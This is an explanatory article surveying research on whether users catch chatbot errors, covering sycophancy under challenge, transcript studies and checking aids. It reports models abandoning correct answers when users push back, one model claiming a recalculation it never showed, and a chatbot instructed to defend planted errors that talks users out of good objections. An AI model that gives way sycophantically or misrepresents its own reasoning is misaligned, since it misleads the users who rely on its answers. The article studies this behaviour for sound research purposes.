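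An ordinary assistant isn't told to defend a particular answer, so these experiments may overstate how well questioning works against a model's misleading answers. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave in despite its instructions. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers conceded in 8% of conversations where they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. A concession was therefore almost conclusive evidence that the answer was false, but concessions were rare, and nearly half concerned the sourdough question. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so people couldn't use its firmness to judge whether an answer was true.

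### Habits that went with fewer errors

Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of their 77 participants to look for signs of over-reliance as they worked on the Moon ranking, the article summary and the trip to Copenhagen. They then used a clustering program to group similar sequences of actions and compared the groups' over-reliance scores.

Participants with low over-reliance tended to read through the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then placed several items in a row on their own. They often edited text after pasting it. One participant asked about conditions on the Moon and how each item could be used there, then worked out a ranking from that information.

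Participants with high over-reliance switched between the chatbot and the ranking three or four times in ten seconds, apparently looking up the chatbot's position for each item. In the travel task, they copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little of it.

Some of this nearly restates the measure, since anyone who pastes a paragraph with a planted error and doesn't edit it has kept the error. Reading the task first is a more interesting sign because it happens before the person sees any advice. But people who read first may also know or care more about the task, and the study did not test whether teaching the habit would help.

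Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window as they composed follow-up questions. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?", which is the right objection to the chatbot's claim about matches. Yet only people with high over-reliance showed this pattern. One participant described raising disagreements with the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me".

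Liu and colleagues interpret this as noticing a possible problem without acting on it effectively. The participants questioned the same model that had made the error, and it had been instructed to defend that error. Nine people are too few to show that asking questions does harm, but their experience is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues. Raising a good objection protects users only if they are prepared to reject a bad reply or look for the answer elsewhere.

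### "Are you sure?" as a test

A person who cannot think of a specific objection can still ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model changes its answer. How much they learn depends on how often the model changes correct answers and how often it changes wrong ones.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. When challenged, it changes its answer in 60% of the cases where it was wrong and 20% of the cases where it was right. These numbers are invented. Over 100 questions, they give:

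| | Holds firm | Changes its answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| First answer wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

If the model holds firm, its answer is 89% likely to be right (64 out of 72). If it retreats, its first answer is still 57% likely to be right (16 out of 28). A retreat is therefore a reason to doubt the first answer, but it does not show that the answer was wrong.

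The general rule is easiest to state in odds, which are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An 80% chance of being right is odds of 4.

odds after a retreat = odds before × (retreat rate when right ÷ retreat rate when wrong)

Here the odds that the first answer was right are 4 × (20 ÷ 60), or about 1.33, which is a 57% chance. If the model retreats equally often in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the user learns nothing from the challenge, as happens when a model always apologises and changes its answer, or never does. This model's first answer is more likely wrong than right after a retreat only if the model retreats more than four times as often when wrong as when right. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 19 times.

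A retreat is also a poor reason to adopt the new answer. Even if all 12 of the abandoned wrong answers became right ones, a user who always took the model's latest answer would get 76 questions right, compared with 80 if they had never questioned the model. The user gains only by treating a retreat as a reason to consult another source. Looking up the 28 abandoned answers would catch 12 of the 20 errors. This imaginary challenge has a d′ of about 1.1 at spotting errors, similar to that of the people with teaching experience who rated videos.

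### How models respond to a challenge

Researchers often measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to the user, by the flip rate, which is the share of answers the model changes when challenged. The flip rate alone can't show whether a challenge is informative, because the changes may include both corrected errors and abandoned correct answers. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, found that a model willing to change its answers does not necessarily change the right ones.

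In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) counted the two kinds of change separately. They asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
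|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 7 (23%) | 14 (8%) | 11 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 10 (14%) | 93 (71%) | 11 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 6 (9%) | 30 (23%) | 11 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 12 (9%) | 14 (19%) | 18 (14%) |

The counts leave out cases where a model swapped one wrong answer for another, so they do not give the full retreat rate for wrong answers, but they do set limits on it. GPT-5.2 initially gave only 67 wrong answers. Even if it had abandoned all of them after "Are you sure?", more than half of its retreats would have been from right answers. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after "You are wrong!". Gemini 3 Pro changed at least nine answers after "Are you sure?", and at least seven of those had been wrong, so a retreat was a useful warning that the first answer was wrong. A user who interpreted GPT-5.2's retreats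 the same way would have been mistaken more than half the time.

Other measurements also vary widely. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models changed 46% of their answers when challenged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found a more favorable balance, with models giving way in about 58% of cases, mostly by moving from a wrong answer to a right one, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025). The balance between corrections and new errors depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with.

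Newer models also vary in how they respond. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. A model may change its answer just because someone asks twice, so they compared each challenge with a control in which they asked again without challenging the answer. Six of the models also answered questions about a simple calculation with a known result, which let the researchers tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or giving up a correct answer.

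On these calculations, a mild challenge made Claude Sonnet 4.6 drop wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points, largely because it redid the calculation. Its replies showed written working 15% of the time in the control and 70% to 91% of the time under most of the challenges, and the great majority of replies with working ended on the right answer. When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When its reply contained no working, it switched 98% of the time. In one example, it announced a recalculation but showed none and gave a new wrong value.

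When a model withdraws an answer and shows new working, the withdrawal therefore deserves more weight than an apology alone, and the user may be able to check the working. A model that stands by its answer can also mislead. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a wrong answer and then challenged it without giving a reason. The model was less likely to drop the answer when it came with a full derivation containing one planted error than when it came with no derivation.

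The wording of a challenge also affects how often a model changes its answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13 points after the confident statement and 22 after the mild question. In tests of three small models, Gupta and colleagues found that naming a rival answer made models 14 to 50 points more likely to end up agreeing with the user. If a user asks "Isn't it 12?" and the model agrees, it may just be repeating the user's suggestion, so a neutral question is a better test. Fanous and colleagues found that objections with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong answers.

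A retreat can also be a sign that the model was unsure. Huang and Zhang found that challenging a model on the moral questions had an effect nearly 40 points larger when its repeated answers were almost evenly split than when they all agreed. According to *Who Flips?* (2026), models are more likely to abandon right answers when given wrong counterarguments in professional law, security studies and moral disputes than in mathematics. Users will also often find it hard to tell in those subjects whether the retreat was justified.

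Repeating a question within one conversation is a weaker test than it seems, because the model's earlier answer is part of its input. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models become more confident in an answer after choosing it, and tend to keep it even when given contrary evidence. Asking in a new conversation removes that influence, and would probably have exposed some of the invented film details, which varied from one reply to the next. It would not expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

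Telling a model what other models answered can backfire. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous wrong answers from other models misled a model much more readily than unanimous right answers corrected it.

### What the user's own knowledge adds

The students who asked ChatGPT "isnt it 12.167?" or pointed out that 6 was on both lists gave it more information than "Are you sure?" would have. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such information helps. They took answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each answer. In one case, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each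 tried to improve the faulty answers, either without feedback or with a message that gave some information about the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3-8B fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86% | 49% |
| There is a problem | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The researchers tested the two vaguer kinds of feedback on a smaller set of answers, so the smallest differences are uncertain. In the full set, telling the smaller model how to fix the error raised its success rate from 43% to 78%. Feedback also helped in a test using 1,000 comments from real users' conversations. Seeing the comment raised the share of cases in which the model dealt with the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because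 the automatic scoring often disagreed with a human annotator.

The larger model fixed most of the planted errors without being told that anything was wrong, which is encouraging. But every answer in the planted-error tests was faulty, so the tests could not show how often the same request would turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-5.2's response to "Are you sure?" shows how serious that problem can be. Errors planted in a good answer may also be easier for a model to detect than errors that come from its own misunderstanding.

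A user who can't judge the answer can only say that something seems wrong. Saying so added about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. The more useful messages require the user to know what the error is, or even how to correct it. Another model may not be able to supply that knowledge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only after feedback and asked a stronger model to compare the corrected and uncorrected answers. It preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time.

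## What records of everyday conversations show

Experiments measure how people handle errors that researchers planted or chose. Records of real conversations show how people behave outside a test, but only through what they typed.

### What users type and what they keep to themselves

A transcript can contain clear evidence that a user noticed a mistake, such as the student's "isnt it 12.167?", as well as complaints, requests for reasons and reworded questions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read just over 100 conversations message by message. They found that more than half of users' messages late in a conversation reacted to the model's previous reply, and that praise was rare. But their category of negative feedback is broad. It includes requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", where the user wants something more but may see nothing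 wrong with the reply.

Software can easily miss these reactions. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any. Newer models probably do better, but the large studies of transcripts all depend on labels that a model assigned.

Users can also doubt an answer silently or check it in another browser tab. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was, which would appear in the transcript, was among the least common.

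People may overstate how often they check chatbot answers. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent chatbot users. 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so. 73.9% felt comfortable telling a chatbot it was wrong, though that doesn't mean they do it.

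Diaries suggest that people check much less when they learn with ChatGPT than with Google. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people learn about nutrition for eight days with one or the other and keep a daily diary of how they did it. In the 98 ChatGPT entries, people mentioned seven checks, three against another source and four against what they already knew. In the 140 Google entries, they mentioned 31. In three more ChatGPT entries, people said they intended to verify something but did not describe doing so.

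The diary prompts asked how people had looked for information but didn't specifically ask whether they had checked it, so the entries probably leave out some checks. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished the study, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements. Still, a description of one particular day is probably better evidence of behaviour than a statement about general habits, and the seven checks in the diaries might all have been missing from a ChatGPT transcript.

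### The AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) is a study of 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, from one week in January 2026. The researchers began with a list of 24 habits of skilled AI use. Eleven of these can show up in a transcript, and Claude Sonnet 4 marked each one as present or absent in every conversation.

The most common habit was iteration and refinement, found in 85.7% of conversations. Anthropic describes this as building on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response and moving to a new task. The figure does not show how often people reject a model's first answer, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out people who read one reply and left. People can also refine a request without doubting the answer, as when someone asks for a shorter version of an email they thought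 was entirely correct.

Habits closer to doubt were much rarer. In the table, an artifact is something Claude produced during the conversation, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

| Habit | All conversations | With iteration | Without iteration | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies missing context | 20.3% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questions Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
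| Checks facts | 8.7% | – | – | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations with iteration, where they built on previous exchanges, as in those without. But 82% of the conversations with iteration contained no such questioning. Part of the difference is nearly automatic, because asking Claude to justify a claim counts as iteration, and a longer conversation offers more chances to ask. Anthropic advises users to keep asking follow-up questions, but acknowledges that the link is only a correlation and that something else, such as task complexity, could explain both the iteration and the questioning.

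Including single exchanges would lower all these rates, since a person who sends one message cannot question the reply. Single exchanges made up 63% of a large set of older ChatGPT conversations. If the share were the same on Claude.ai, users would question the reasoning in about 6% of all conversations and visibly check facts in about 3%.

Anthropic did not record whether Claude's answers were right, so none of these figures measures the share of errors that users caught. The 15.8% could be mostly users catching errors or mostly users doubting correct answers.

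When Claude produced an artifact, users gave more detailed instructions but did less visible checking. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share in which they questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. The drop is more striking because users iterated in more of the artifact conversations (94.1% against 84.5%), and iteration elsewhere went with more questioning.

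Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may see no need to question polished work because it looks finished. The tasks may also differ, since factual precision matters less in designing a screen than in writing a legal analysis. Or users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. This last explanation is strong for code, because running a program is often a better test than asking the model about it. It is weaker for documents, which can't be tested that way, but Anthropic's figures combine code and documents.

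### Invisible failures

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) tried to identify which of 100,000 English conversations had gone wrong. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. They date from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, and the models were mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

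An invisible failure is a failed exchange in which the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. The study labeled 62,557 of the conversations (63%) as containing some failure.

| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed (some of each) | 5,557 | 9% |

Both authors work for Bigspin AI, an AI monitoring company, and Potts is also at Stanford. They recommend their categories of failure to companies that monitor AI products, so they have a commercial interest in finding that complaints miss most failures. They have published their data and code, so others can check the work.

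The failure rate depends on how models labelled the conversations. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the conversation from a summary of the tags, without reading the transcript. GPT-5.4 classified a sample of 10,000 and agreed with Opus 94% of the time, but both models used the same summaries, which makes agreement easier. When each read the transcripts instead, agreement fell to 86%. Agreement on the original tags for factual errors was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

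Labelling mistakes would also tend to inflate the share of failures counted as invisible. If a model wrongly marks a good conversation as a failure, the satisfied user has no reason to complain, so the supposed failure will usually count as invisible. Failures also include more than wrong answers. In one common type, the silent mismatch, the AI gives a plausible reply to a slightly different request from the one the user had in mind, and the labelling model had to guess what the user wanted.

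### Why silence doesn't show that users missed an error

The study's instructions to the labelling model define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or react to. This definition groups users who missed an error with users who saw it but said nothing.

Many users had no chance to say anything. In 63% of the 100,000 conversations the user sent only one message. Among conversations with more than one, invisible failures made up about 50% of all failures instead of 79%. By the paper's figures, somewhere between half and three-quarters of all the invisible failures came from single exchanges. (The range is wide because the figures imply that about 57% of single exchanges failed, while a separate sample of them had a failure rate of 42%.)

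The most common category of invisible failure is the walkaway, in which the conversation stops without resolving the user's problem and the user doesn't complain. Walkaways include users who read a useless answer and search the web instead. They also include users who believed a wrong answer, if the labelling model classified their goal as unmet. Potts and Sudhof suggest that walkaways are common because failures drive users to abandon the conversation. If they are right, many of these users noticed the failure.

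Other records support the idea that people stop using a chatbot when it gives them trouble. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* followed 36 students through more than a year of donated messages. Signs of strain, such as revised prompts and expressions of frustration, predicted that a student would stop using ChatGPT. An apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of greater use the following week. Separate transcripts would not show that a student had given up on the tool, even if they included the student's last conversation.

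The confidence trap, another common category, is better evidence that users miss errors. In these conversations, the model states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. A user whose next message builds on the false claim probably believed it, but if there is no next message, the labelling model has inferred acceptance from the lack of a reply.

Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models fail in the same way. They took 2,000 single messages from WildChat and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer them. Failures fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models, which is good evidence that models have improved. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the problem persists. But no user saw the new replies, so nobody could have complained about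 them, and the test can't show whether people notice the remaining errors.

The drop in failures is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 was judging its own answers and those of comparable models. Potts and Sudhof argue that their labels for the old conversations are reliable partly because the labelling model was far more capable than the models it judged, an advantage that was largely gone in the new test.

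A follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), sampled WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how skilfully each user worked with the AI. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most skilled, 64% contained a failure, but 22.1% of those failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof conclude that skilled users take on harder tasks and push back when something goes wrong.

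Part of this result is circular. The model rated users' skill from the same transcripts, counting questioning and refining as skill and passive acceptance as a lack of it. Users who object to bad answers therefore get higher ratings, and their objections also make failures visible. The contrast is smaller per conversation. An invisible failure occurred in about 21% of the least skilled users' conversations (0.24 × 0.856) and about 14% of the most skilled users' (0.64 × 0.221).

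The follow-up also found that failures on more complex tasks were less likely to be visible, after accounting for skill and conversation length. This could be because people miss more errors on hard questions, find it harder to say what is wrong, or decide that arguing is not worth the effort.

### Failures that users reported themselves

Asking users is the obvious way to learn what they thought but did not say in a conversation. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated that it had not met the student's goal.

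By that standard, 23% of the conversations failed, although the average satisfaction rating was 4.19. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and wrote that ChatGPT "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". The researchers found no sign of failure in the transcript. A labelling model that found the errors would have classed them as invisible, even though the student had noticed at least some of them.

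Other students described abandoning conversations that they knew had failed, even if their last messages didn't show it. One stopped a lengthy attempt to fix some code because continuing felt like "too much work". Another gave up on ChatGPT's overcomplicated code and wrote the program without its help.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed more often than single exchanges (30% versus 12%), and failed conversations had about twice as many user messages on average. This makes iteration a less reliable sign of skill, because some of the iteration in Anthropic's sample may have come from users trying to rescue a conversation that had gone badly. Harder tasks could also lead to both longer conversations and more failures.

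The pilot and the WildChat study have opposite limitations. In the pilot, a student who believed a false answer would have reported a success, so the 23% leaves out the errors that people miss. Only seven reports involved factual errors, a count that Ojewale and colleagues regard as a minimum. The students also chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. Because the two studies also differed in their users, models and definitions of failure, the gap between 23% and the 63% in WildChat can't be read as the share of failures that people overlook.

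### Estimating the everyday catch rate

People catch an error in everyday use if they reject the wrong answer, whether or not they tell the model. If *v* is the share of wrong answers that users openly reject in the chat, and *s* is the share of the remaining wrong answers that they reject without saying so, then

catch rate = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *s*

Suppose users openly reject 12% of wrong answers. If they silently reject a tenth of the rest, the catch rate is about 21%. If they silently reject half of the rest, it is 56%. Researchers can estimate the open rejection rate, *v*, from transcripts, but they must account for users who object to an answer and then accept it after the model's replies persuade them. Transcripts provide almost no information about *s*, the share of the remaining wrong answers that users silently reject. Laboratory catch rates range from 15% to 92%, too widely to settle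 the question.

A proper estimate would start with a random sample of answers, including those from single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues propose something similar, an optional mode that would automatically save a random share of each volunteer's conversations. People who know the subject would then have to check the answers, including those nobody complained about, against sources other than the model to establish which were wrong. Researchers would also need to measure the false alarm rate.

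The next step would be to find out what the silent users did. Researchers can track some of this. *The Decision to Verify*, for example, recorded whether participants visited other web pages after reading a chatbot's answer. But a visit doesn't prove that someone caught an error. In that study, people who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they judged what they read better. Researchers could also see whether the wrong claim remained in the user's finished work, as Liu and colleagues did with the planted errors in their travel plans and summaries.

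To learn whether users accept answers that never lead to a piece of work, researchers would have to ask them soon after each answer. They would have to ask about both right and wrong answers, so that the question didn't hint at a mistake. They should also ask each person only rarely, since frequent questions could make people more careful than usual.

*The Decision to Verify* found that whether people checked answers depended mostly on the person, so a few answers from each of many users would be more informative than many answers from a few users. About 100 wrong answers, each from a different user, would be enough to estimate the share that users catch to within 10 percentage points. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, researchers would need to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones, and more if the model is more accurate.

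## What helps people check

Nobody knows how many errors people catch in everyday use, but researchers have tested several ways to help them catch more. Some aids change how willing people are to accept an answer. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes, for example, may only make people more suspicious of every answer. Other aids can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A sign that the model is unsure of a particular answer can do this if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Aids can also reduce the effort of checking, as a link to the right page of a manual does.

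*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids for checking AI advice. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to count by eye. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second also saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information, and a third saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

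The table counts only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. d′ is calculated from the published rates. In the jar task, advice counts as wrong if following it would not have improved the estimate, and any move towards the advice counts as accepting it.

| Task and form of advice | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jars: plain advice | 15% | 9% | 0.3 |
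| Jars: final number withheld | 43% | 33% | 0.3 |
| LSAT: plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| LSAT: disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| LSAT: uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| LSAT: final answer withheld | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

Withholding the final number for the jars nearly tripled the catch rate, but the false alarm rate also rose enough that d′ did not change. People became warier without getting better at telling good advice from bad. With a model that is right on 80 questions out of 100, people would catch about 6 more errors and reject about 19 more right answers at those rates. That is worthwhile only if errors do serious harm, or if people can look up whatever they reject, so that a false alarm takes extra time but they still get the right answer.

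The disclaimer is the only aid that improved both rates, but I would not conclude much from that. The same sentence appeared under every answer, so it didn't show which answers were wrong, and people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't. There were only two LSAT questions, and the disclaimer did not clearly improve results on the jar task. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would learn to ignore a permanent warning. Across all the groups, participants got 46% of the LSAT questions right after seeing the advice, up from 36% before, but they would have got about 50% right by accepting every answer.

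### Answering before seeing the model's answer

People who commit to an answer before seeing the model's can compare the two, and a mismatch gives them a reason to look closer. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

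When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three other designs together. But overall, the two groups found the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the three designs lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain from following fewer wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two.

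The designs also helped some people more than others. People who enjoy effortful thinking followed 77% of wrong suggestions without the designs and 57% with them. For everyone else, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The people who gained most also preferred seeing the suggestion at once, so it is doubtful that they would choose the designs in a product.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three interventions of this type failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In an earlier experiment, the teachers who rated videos committed to their own ratings first but still missed more than half of the planted errors.

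A calculation suggests why answering before seeing the model's answer may do little on hard questions. It assumes a question with five options, a model that is right 80% of the time, and a person whose errors are independent of the model's and spread evenly over the wrong options.

| Person's accuracy alone | Model is right if they agree | Model is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87% | 77% |
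| 80% | 98% | 46% |

When a user's own first answer differs from the AI's, the disagreement is a serious warning if the user knows the subject, but it barely changes the odds that the AI is wrong if the user is mostly guessing. In that case, the two minutes spent on a first answer might be better used to check the AI's answer.

### Stated uncertainty

A model could help people decide what to check by saying "I'm not sure" about the answers that need checking. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues as evidence that such first-person phrases can reduce over-reliance. Participants in that experiment answered medical questions and could consult other sources. According to *The Decision to Verify*, those who searched the web agreed less blindly with the AI and were more accurate, but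 people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

Hedges help people choose which answers to check when they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and hedges on half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. It then hedges on 18 answers, 10 of which are wrong, so someone who checks only those 18 finds half the errors. If the model hedged equally often on right and wrong answers, checking the hedged ones would find no more errors, on average, than checking the same number at random.

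In the LSAT experiment, highlighting raised the catch rate by 18 points but also raised the false alarm rate by 14. The highlights marked words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, but a word can have a low probability just because several phrasings would work. People who saw the highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with wording that matched a model's internal confidence in the whole answer.

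### Models that decline to answer

A model can also withhold the answers it is least sure of. If the model in the last example declined 20 questions, 12 of which it would have got wrong, it would be right on 72 of the 80 it answered, or 90%. The answers the user sees would be right more often, even if the user were no better at checking them. But the user would lose 8 right answers and have to look elsewhere for all 20.

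Wolczynski and colleagues tested how an AI's declining to advise on some decisions affects people's response to the advice it does give. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, each with two good options and several poor ones. Some were told that the AI would speak when its input was likely to help, and it then declined to advise on two of the decisions. For others, it always advised. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice.

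| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else was not statistically significant. Declining to advise seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the AI's advice. On questions they had first answered badly, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, and went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes declined. The effect depended on how expert people felt, and their actual accuracy did not predict it.

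Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to self-rated experts finding advice easier to weigh up when the AI sometimes declined to give it. But they estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase. Another possible explanation is that the AI that always gave advice sometimes urged people to swap one good option for another, which may have annoyed those who felt they knew the subject. The researchers found no sign that more disagreements led to less acceptance, but the group was small.

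The experiment measured only how willing people were to accept the AI's advice. The advice was always sound and the AI declined to answer at random, so there were no errors to catch. In real use, higher acceptance would be welcome if the model declined mostly the questions it would have got wrong, but harmful if it declined other questions instead and people trusted its remaining answers more.

### Verification buttons and friendly chatbots

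Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether an easy way to check answers would counteract a chatbot's persuasive manner. Each of their 477 participants asked a health assistant one question and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational. It came with either a small warning icon, a button that people could click to check the answer, a button that they had to click before going on, or no means of checking.

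Liao and Sundar think people trusted the more conversational version more because a chatty style suppresses their usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. According to McVerry, the icon alone did not help, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could click it did.

People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, which could explain part of the difference. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking would have restored people's confidence in a true answer or made them doubt it too.

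In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. Each question had a button that opened a web search. 82 participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 visited none. Visiting more of these pages did not predict higher accuracy. Online sources conflict on these questions, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading answers in the search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm a wrong answer.

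The study also adds behavioural evidence for Liao and Sundar's finding about style. When the chatbot was wrong, a warm version with emojis and friendly remarks roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. The warm version did not clearly lower people's accuracy, perhaps because many who rejected the neutral version's wrong answer chose another wrong answer.

### Tracing a faulty step

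Looking up an answer helps little if the error is deep inside a long calculation. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, the maze research behind the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort, suggests that a display should help if it makes following the reasoning easier than redoing it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested displays that show only part of the reasoning, with 264 people finding shortest paths through networks and 210 correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions protect people less than complete ones. Giving people something they can check may matter more than making them work harder.

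ReasonDiag, the tool described in *When the Chain Breaks*, is designed to help people check long solutions. It splits a solution into sentences and maps which steps depend on which earlier ones. It also compares factual claims with web sources and tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Suspect steps appear in red, with red arcs leading to the later steps that rely on them.

One participant, a mathematics student, used the tool on the 97-step solution. She clicked on the final answer and followed the red path back to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column, but had not reduced the digit there. In another case, a user saw that the model had first given a baseball statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later presented it as fact. Someone who read only the conclusion would not have seen that caveat.

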